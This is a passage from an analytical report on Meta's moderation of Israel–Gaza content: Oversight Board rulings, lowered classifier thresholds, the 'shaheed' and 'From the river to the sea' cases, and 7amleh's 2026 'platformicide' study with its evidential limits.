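Meta had already restored both posts, so neither ruling required it to do anything more on its platforms. In its *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) and *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023), Meta acknowledged the disagreement over recommendations but promised no change. The Board made no new formal recommendations in either decision, so Meta did not owe it a formal reply.

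### The lowered thresholds

After 7 October, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds of its classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. It told the Board that this applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Meta made the change because violent posts had surged, it had too few reviewers to check them all, and it preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

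In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a classifier scores 1,000 posts, 260 of which break the rules. Meta first removes every post that scores above 0.9, then lowers the threshold to 0.5.

| Threshold (invented) | Rule-breaking posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Rule-breaking posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95 | 5 | 165 |
| 0.5 | 215 | 85 | 45 |

The lower threshold catches more than twice as many rule-breaking posts, but it removes 17 times as many harmless ones. A person checking appeals could restore many of those 85 harmless posts, but they stay down if the classifier's score also decides the appeal, as happened with the Al-Shifa video.

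The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary measures of this kind, but it criticized Meta for having too little human oversight of its automated systems while the measures were in force. It also noted that Meta had still not restored the old thresholds by 11 December. The suspension of strikes reduced the harm to users, but as Meta described it, the suspension covered only removals based on the bank of known videos. It is unclear whether users whose posts were removed by a classifier also benefited.

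The Al-Shifa case is better evidence about the lack of human review than about the lower thresholds. The Board said only that the lower threshold "may have" made the error worse. Meta's system rejected the appeal with high confidence, so the classifier might have removed the video under the old threshold too. The Board also repeated an earlier request for figures on how many posts Meta removes automatically under each rule and how many of those it restores after human review. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how many harmless posts Meta removed because of the lower thresholds.

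The Board did not publish the thresholds. The known figures come from the Wall Street Journal, where Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and Newley Purnell described the internal dispute in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). They wrote that Meta had tightened its filters against hostile Instagram comments across the region, then tightened them again only for the Palestinian territories, a step Muslim employees protested. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* relayed the Journal's figures, in which the threshold fell from 80% to 40% in the region and then to 25% for Palestinians. Meta said this was because more of the comments from Palestinians broke its rules. The Intercept (2023) also gave the Journal's figures of 80% and 25%, and said they applied to "hostile speech".

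With a 25% threshold, Meta would act on many comments that its own classifier rated as probably harmless. If the scores were accurate probabilities, about three in four comments just above the threshold would break no rule.

The Journal's account of a separate Palestinian threshold is hard to reconcile with what Meta told the Board about Israel and Gaza. Both could be accurate if they describe different systems, because the Journal's story was about suppressing comments and the Board's decisions were about removing posts. The Board did not address the discrepancy. Even the same threshold can affect two languages differently if the classifier is worse in one. The Journal reported that Meta's tools had difficulty processing Palestinian Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well.

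### What 7amleh said

7amleh had criticised the thresholds before the Board announced the cases. In *Digital Suppression During War* (2023), a report on the first month of the war, it called them one of the main reasons for the over-enforcement of Palestinian content and wrote that Meta's systems now needed only 25% confidence to take down "Arabic/Palestinian content". This went beyond the Journal's reporting, which concerned hostile comments from the Palestinian territories, not removals of Arabic content in general.

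On 16 November 7amleh launched a petition with several American groups, including the digital rights organisation Fight for the Future (2023). The groups demanded more human moderation and full transparency about Meta's use of automation. The announcement correctly described the measure as hiding hostile content, but gave the threshold for "large parts of the Middle East" as 25% rather than the reported 40%.

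Some of 7amleh's other evidence was more direct. Ihab Al-Jariri, an editor at the Palestinian outlet 24FM, had told Al Jazeera that his outlet published the same news in Arabic, English and Hebrew, and that Meta restricted only the Arabic version. If he was right, subject matter cannot explain the difference. But this is one outlet's account, and it doesn't show whether the cause was a threshold, a poor classifier or a different rule. 7amleh also objected that Meta had blocked the Arabic hashtag for "Al-Aqsa Flood" but not the Hebrew one for "Swords of Iron". That comparison is weaker, because the first was Hamas's name for an attack that Meta had designated and the second was Israel's name for its military campaign.

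Nashif said in the petition's announcement that the crisis had made clear that Meta was "not doing nearly enough". In CJR's *Tracking lost pro-Palestinian posts* (27 November 2023), he gave Meta a little credit for its efforts to improve its classifiers, including new ones for Hebrew, but said they were "not very effective". He also rejected Meta's claim to enforce its rules equally.

Neither Nashif nor 7amleh is known to have commented on the two rulings or on the Board's decision to take one post from each side. The Board said it chose the posts because both were typical of the appeals it was getting from the region. 7amleh's complaint was that Meta did not make mistakes equally often on both sides, and the pairing is not evidence that it did. The two errors also had different causes. A classifier misclassified the hospital video, while the hostage video did break a rule that Meta was slow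 to relax.

The rulings support part of what 7amleh had asked for. 7amleh wanted Meta to disclose whether its automated systems moderated content correctly, and to use more human moderators in crises. It had also warned that over-enforcement was erasing documentation of human rights violations. The Board urged Meta to preserve evidence of possible war crimes for longer than the one year it kept removed posts. But the Board had made similar requests in earlier cases unrelated to Palestine, so the overlap is not evidence of 7amleh's influence.

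7amleh had more access to Meta than to the Oversight Board's proceedings in these cases. In December 2023 a coalition of digital rights groups requested a meeting with Meta's leadership, and on 22 February 2024 the groups met Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs. According to 7amleh's *Palestinian and global digital rights groups bring top Meta executive* (2024), they raised over-enforcement, algorithmic bias and how Meta's response to the war compared with its response to other conflicts. Jalal Abukhater, 7amleh's advocacy manager, welcomed Clegg's commitment to keep talking to the groups.

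### "From the river to the sea"

In May 2024 the Board took up three Facebook posts with the phrase "From the river to the sea", which refers to the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean. This time Meta had left the posts up, and users who had reported them wanted them removed. All three dated from November 2023:

- a comment with the phrase as a hashtag, alongside "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag;
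- an image of watermelon slices spelling out the phrase, with the words "Palestine will be free", which had about 8 million views and drew reports from 937 users;
- a Canadian community organisation's statement, reshared by a Facebook page, which condemned the "senseless slaughter" of Palestinians and ended with the phrase.

Moderators had checked some of the reports about the watermelon image and found no violation. Meta's systems closed the appeals in all three cases without human review.

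On 4 September 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decisions. The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) found that none of the posts called for violence, attacked Jews or Israelis, or mentioned Hamas. Board members disagreed about how Meta should treat the phrase in other posts.

The majority reasoned that the phrase has no single meaning. Hamas put it in its 2017 charter, and some people use it to call for the violent destruction of Israel. But it is older than Hamas, and others use it to call for equal rights, a Palestinian state or a ceasefire. The majority would let Meta remove a post for other elements, such as a call for violence, but never for the phrase alone. They also opposed using the phrase to trigger review, because automated systems are bad at judging context.

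A minority thought that 7 October had changed what the phrase conveys. They wanted Meta to presume that it glorifies Hamas and to remove it unless there were clear signals that the user did not endorse Hamas or the attack. Meta would give its moderators guidance on those signals. The two sides differed mainly on ambiguous posts, which the majority would leave up and the minority would remove.

It is hard to tell how strict the minority's rule would be. The minority agreed that all three posts contained clear enough signals to stay up, but the watermelon image had no caption and its only message was that Palestine would be free. If that message is a clear enough signal, the rule might affect few posts beyond those that contain the phrase alone.

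Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Oversight Board Rules ‘From the River to the Sea’* described the minority's proposal as a blanket ban with an exception for clear signals, and called it an excessive restriction on speech. As an example of how badly such exceptions can work, it cited the removal of a Human Rights Watch video in July 2024. Meta's automated tools took the video down although its Arabic caption accused Hamas-led groups of war crimes on 7 October. Formal appeals failed, and Meta restored the video only after an informal intervention. If Meta's systems can miss a condemnation that explicit, they would probably miss subtler signs that a user does not support Hamas.

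Researchers commissioned by the Board found 1,400 uses of the phrase in English on Facebook in the six months before the attack and 82,082 in the nearly six months after it, while uses in Arabic rose only from 1,600 to 2,880. The researchers found no posts that explicitly called for the death of Jews or supported the attack. But, as in the Board's review of posts with "shaheed", they could see only public content that Meta had left up. Meta gave the Board no figures on removed posts that contained the phrase.

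The Board's three recommendations concerned data, not Meta's treatment of the phrase. The Board asked Meta to give researchers, journalists and civil society groups prompt access to its new Content Library, to make that tool at least as good as CrowdTangle, which Meta had just shut down, and to carry out BSR's recommendation to track how much content attacks people for characteristics such as religion.

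The Board received 2,412 public comments, its second-highest total for any case according to SMEX. It cited SMEX, Access Now and Human Rights Watch, and on the other side the Anti-Defamation League and NGO Monitor, but did not mention 7amleh. There is no confirmed comment from 7amleh, though it may have sent one, since the Board publishes comments only with the commenters' consent and many on its portal carry no name. 7amleh's petition partner, the American group Fight for the Future, filed its own comment, *The Dangers of Restricting the Phrase “From the River to the Sea”* (2024), opposing "heavy-handed moderation and censorship" of the phrase.

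## What Meta did and how 7amleh judged it

Meta answered the Board's seven "shaheed" recommendations in May 2024 and upgraded its answer to two of them on 2 July. Between those dates, it tested the Board's shorter list of three signals of violence, because it had never studied what would stay up without the other three. Its teams tried new instructions on real posts from places where people often use the word "shaheed". They concluded that the Board's signals caught the most harmful posts without removing too much else, so Meta dropped the rest. It published no figures from this test.

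| What the Board asked | Meta's promise, May 2024 | Change on 2 July 2024 | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow "shaheed" unless the post has a signal of violence or breaks another rule | Assess feasibility | Full implementation | Rule changed, probably around September 2024 |
| 2. Publish examples of violating posts | Full implementation | None | Promised alongside the rule change |
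| 3. Change reviewers' instructions | Assess feasibility | Full implementation | Promised alongside the rule change |
| 4. Explain designation and publish totals for the list | Explanation only | None | Totals refused |
| 5. Audit the list regularly | Full implementation | None | Promised; Meta was finalising the process in May 2024 |
| 6. Explain accuracy checks and publish classifier results by language or region | Explanation only | None | Results refused; Meta considers it complete |
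| 7. Explain classifiers and confidence thresholds | Full implementation | None | Meta considers it complete |

In May, Meta had also doubted that reviewers could consistently apply the exceptions for reporting and neutral discussion. Its example was a post calling a designated person "shaheed" next to a photo of that person with a weapon. In July it accepted the exceptions but did not explain how reviewers would decide whether such a post qualified.

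### What Meta refused

Meta would not publish totals for its list of designated entities. It argued that people could misinterpret the numbers without the full list, and that they would be "data without meaning". This argument is weak because Meta itself withholds the list. The Board's opinion had also already given such figures for 2022, which showed that Meta rarely removed anyone from the list.

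Meta also refused to publish classifier results by language or region, citing "a number of limitations" that it did not name. The one improvement it disclosed is that it now also measures accuracy for different types of violation. Meta may therefore have a better idea of which posts it wrongly removes, but outsiders do not.

In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta wrote that it was preparing a confidential overview for the Board of how accurately it enforced policies including this one. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced public data on the precision of enforcement worldwide. A worldwide figure can improve while moderation in Arabic gets worse, so it doesn't replace what the Board asked for.

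Meta declared the seventh recommendation complete after updating several web pages in late 2024. Meta says the pages explain how its models make predictions and when people review posts. The only thresholds Meta mentions in its description are those for penalties against accounts, but the Board had asked about the confidence thresholds for posts.

When Meta says it has completed a recommendation, the Oversight Board makes its own assessment and looks for published evidence. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), such evidence showed that by August 2025 Meta had fully implemented 60 of the Board's 317 recommendations and partially implemented 47.

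### The 19.5% rise

The Board's data team tried to measure the effect of the new "shaheed" rule. It used the Meta Content Library, to which Meta had given the Board access, as Turner (2025) reported in *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*. The team counted posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. If the 31,498 posts the team collected cover both periods in full, the number rose from about 72 a day to about 86.

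More posts with the word were therefore reaching large audiences, as one would expect if Meta had stopped removing some of them or if users had become less afraid to use it. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) presents the figure as the impact of the rule change. But the Board described no comparison group, such as posts with a similar word that the rule had never covered, and other things changed at the same time. Israeli soldiers killed Yahya Sinwar in October 2024, which would have prompted many posts with the word. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its overall moderation and changed how it recommends political content.

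Even if the new rule caused the whole rise, 19.5% would not be the share of posts Meta had wrongly removed. The library contains only posts Meta left up. The count also includes posts about people whom the old rule never covered, and few ordinary users get 50,000 views. To measure wrongful removals, the Board would need to know how many posts Meta removed because of the word before and after the change, and how many of those a careful reviewer would have left up. Meta has not published either number.

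### The older demands

Meta has done more to change its rules than to publish figures about them. It commissioned the independent review that the Board had requested in 2021, and it added definitions and examples to its policy on dangerous organisations. It also followed BSR's advice to create a way for entities to be removed from its list of such organisations. Under criteria announced in January 2024, an entity can be removed only if it is no longer involved in violence or hate and is not a symbol of either. It cannot be removed while it is on the US government's lists of terrorists or drug kingpins, however much it has changed.

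It is less clear whether Meta has loosened the policy itself. In August 2023 it announced that it was starting to allow more social and political discussion of designated groups. In *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*, a study published by 7amleh, Cristiano (2026) argues that Meta reversed course that December by widening the range of posts it could remove. The study's figures don't clearly support this. Among cases where the rule applied is known, the policy accounted for 62.7% before 7 October 2023 and 48.4% afterwards.

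The Board's 2021 recommendation on government removal requests stayed open for more than four years. In early 2025 Meta was still working out what to count. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta declared the recommendation complete, citing reports on requests from EU member states and from Türkiye. Neither report covers Israel, so Meta still has not met the 2021 demand for figures on the Israeli Cyber Unit. SMEX explained that government requests matter because Meta blocks a post only in the requesting country when the government invokes national law, but removes it worldwide when the government invokes Meta's own rules.

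Meta refused the 2021 demands for data on the list and on automated errors, as it did similar requests in the "shaheed" recommendations. The demand for a full audit is also unmet, because BSR said its study was not one.

The Oversight Board was still pressing Meta on several of these points in 2024. It welcomed the July announcement and said it hoped Meta would become more open about how it designates groups and measures accuracy. In September it pressed Meta on BSR's advice to track attacks on people based on characteristics such as religion, but Meta decided to take no further action, citing limited resources and capacity. The tracking could have helped both sides, since it would have produced figures on antisemitic as well as Islamophobic posts.

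### SMEX's criticism and 7amleh's verdict

SMEX called Meta's May 2024 reply "far from satisfying". It welcomed the end of the blanket ban but complained of vague promises, such as one to publish examples of violating posts with no date given. It rejected Meta's argument about the list as circular and considered the link between delisting and US politics biased against Muslims and Arabic speakers. It also thought Meta was using the difficulty of judging pictures of weapons as an excuse to ignore the news value of posts.

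Meta dealt with part of this in July, when it committed to the new rule in full. SMEX also wrote that Meta had completely ignored the question about thresholds. That is slightly unfair, because Meta did answer the recommendation, though without explaining how it sets the thresholds. SMEX wanted Meta to publish the list of dangerous organisations and a list of banned terms, and to report progress against clear goals and timelines.

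7amleh judged Meta's treatment of Palestinians as a whole. In December 2024 it published testimonies from Palestinian influencers, journalists and media outlets. Middle East Eye's *Meta censorship is having a 'devastating' impact on Palestinian news sources* reports that there were 20. Dawn's *Meta ‘silencing Palestinian content and suppressing the Palestinian narrative’* (2024) quotes 7amleh in its headline.

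By 2026 the charge had become "platformicide", which Cristiano's study defines as the "structural and intentional erasure" of Palestinians' presence on social media. Nashif discussed the term in an interview with +972 Magazine, which Salama introduced in *Meta censoring Palestinian content*. The charge goes well beyond Nashif's March 2024 argument about "shaheed". The study gives Meta some credit on that word, reporting that cases fell after Meta changed its approach, and attributes the change to advocacy by 7amleh and others.

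7amleh has also looked for other ways to pressure Meta. According to 7amleh (2026), it took Palestinian complaints to Meta's shareholders in the first half of 2026, and in May it met partners in Brussels to discuss how litigation could hold technology companies accountable.

### Five years of cases

7amleh released the study on 9 June 2026. According to Utrecht University's *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021-2025*, it came out of a three-year partnership with Fabio Cristiano, a conflict researcher at the university, whose students helped with the research. The data came from 7or, 7amleh's online form for reporting violations of digital rights. Users who thought Meta had treated them wrongly submitted a report, often with a screenshot, and 7amleh could then appeal to Meta through a channel for trusted partners. Ahmad Qadi, whose past posts NGO Monitor had criticised, and the team behind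 the form are credited with collecting the data.

The researchers analysed 3,520 cases from January 2021 to December 2025, split almost evenly between Facebook and Instagram. They sorted the cases by the rule Meta had applied, the penalty and Meta's reply to any appeal. They also compared cases from before and after 7 October 2023.

| Category | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Rule applied | Identifiable in 1,144 cases; 654 of these (57.2%) fell under the policy on dangerous organisations |
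| Penalty | Suspension 33.7%, other account restrictions 29.5%, removal of a post 25% |
| Appeals by 7amleh | 2,828 submitted; no reply to 1,355 (48%) |
| Outcome | Meta reversed its action in 926 cases |

In two thirds of the cases, the researchers could not tell which rule Meta had applied, either from Meta's messages or from their own reading. Users can hardly argue that they followed a rule if they don't know which one it was. Among the journalists' cases where the rule was known, 71% fell under the policy on dangerous organisations.

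In some of these cases, Meta repeated its mistake from the 2021 Al Jazeera case more than three years after the Board's ruling. In October 2024 it removed a journalist's post that quoted Naim Qassem, the leader of Hezbollah, by name and in quotation marks. In April 2025 it removed a post in which the same journalist relayed a Hamas statement about a ceasefire proposal. Both posts attributed the words to their source, so Meta's own exception for news reporting should have protected them. Meta later restored both.

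The study found only 17 cases involving "shaheed", and the researchers judged 12 of them unfair. One was a farewell to Sameh Aqtash, who was shot near Hawara in 2023 and had no known ties to an armed group. His case supports a necessary step in Nashif's argument, because Meta had apparently applied a rule about designated people to remove a post about someone else.

Cristiano found no "shaheed" cases from July 2024 onwards. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven by the end of 2025, so the new rule may have helped. However, the study also includes a news post about the funeral of a "martyr" killed in Nablus in April 2025, which Meta removed and later restored. The researchers did not count it as a "shaheed" case, and it is unclear what triggered the removal.

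The study treats the Board mainly as a source of policy change. It describes the opinion on "shaheed" and the December 2023 rulings, but it does not report whether any of the 3,520 users appealed to the Board. The study's eleven recommendations all concern what Meta should do, including publishing the full list of dangerous organisations, auditing moderation since 7 October, and disclosing voluntary requests from governments.

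### What the cases can show

The study's strongest evidence is the 926 reversals, because they depend on Meta's decisions rather than 7amleh's opinion. Many users had a penalty lifted after 7amleh intervened, but a reversal isn't always an admission of error, since some cases involved hacked accounts.

The researchers' own judgements are less reliable, because only 620 cases came with a screenshot of the content that Meta had acted on. Some figures also conflict. In one passage the study places all 465 cases from media outlets under the policy on dangerous organisations, but elsewhere it gives the number under that policy as 102.

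The study concludes that Meta's moderation became less accurate after 7 October. Part of its evidence is that Meta's admissions of wrongly removing content rose from 0.8% to 23% of replies and non-replies. But the share of cases that Meta reversed rose only from 24% to 30%, so much of the increase in admissions may come from Meta explaining its reversals more often. The share of appeals that Meta left unanswered fell from 58.8% to 31.8%.

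The researchers' ratings have a similar problem. Among cases in which Meta had communicated with the user or 7amleh, the share they judged unfair rose from 20.6% to 51.5%. But they could not assess nearly three quarters of the earlier cases, compared with 43% of the later ones. Among the cases they could assess, that share rose much less, from 78% to 90%.

None of these percentages is an error rate for Meta. Calculating one would require a total, such as all the times Meta restricted Palestinian users, and a check of a random sample of those decisions. People who report to 7amleh already think Meta was wrong, and many others never report. The study's figures are consistent with Meta having restricted Palestinian posts and accounts 10,000 times in five years, which would make the 926 reversals about 9% of its decisions, or a million times, which would make them less than 0.1%.

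Cristiano acknowledges that the sample is not random and cannot show whether Meta treats Palestinian content worse than other content. This makes the claim of intentional erasure hard to support, since it would need evidence of Meta's motives. According to *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026), an Anadolu news agency report carried by The Express Tribune, the study did not conclude that Meta had deliberately censored individual users. This account is more cautious than the study's own summary.

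7amleh's quarterly counts are even harder to use as a measure of Meta's errors. Its *July - September 2026 Quarterly Report* counts 308 violations, but the published summary does not specify how many concerned Meta, and the total includes hate speech and incitement against Palestinians as well as censorship. Removals may be a small part of such totals. 7amleh's *Hashtag Palestine 2025* documented 3,452 violations in 2025, while 7amleh received only 538 censorship complaints through its form that year.

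For the previous quarter, 7amleh's *Quarterly Report April – June 2026* attributed 414 violations to Facebook and Instagram, about half of the 812 in its breakdown by platform. Its monthly figures add up to 727, possibly because some cases involved more than one platform. The third-quarter count is less than half of either total, but that doesn't show that Meta or other companies improved. 7amleh warned that an earlier decrease might reflect changes in how people report.

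Meta's response in the Express Tribune article is a general statement that predates the study and does not address the 926 reversals or the unanswered appeals. In it, Meta said it was working to make Arabic moderation more accurate, send posts to reviewers who know the relevant dialect, and explain its decisions more clearly. BSR had identified the problem with dialects in 2022.

According to the Board, Meta resolved 81% of the cases it received across the trusted-partner channel within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier. 7amleh's experience was much worse, though it covers a longer period and Meta told 7amleh that 100 of its appeals had gone to the wrong channel. Even so, 7amleh got no answer to nearly a third of its appeals after 7 October, which is worse service than the Board's figure suggests.
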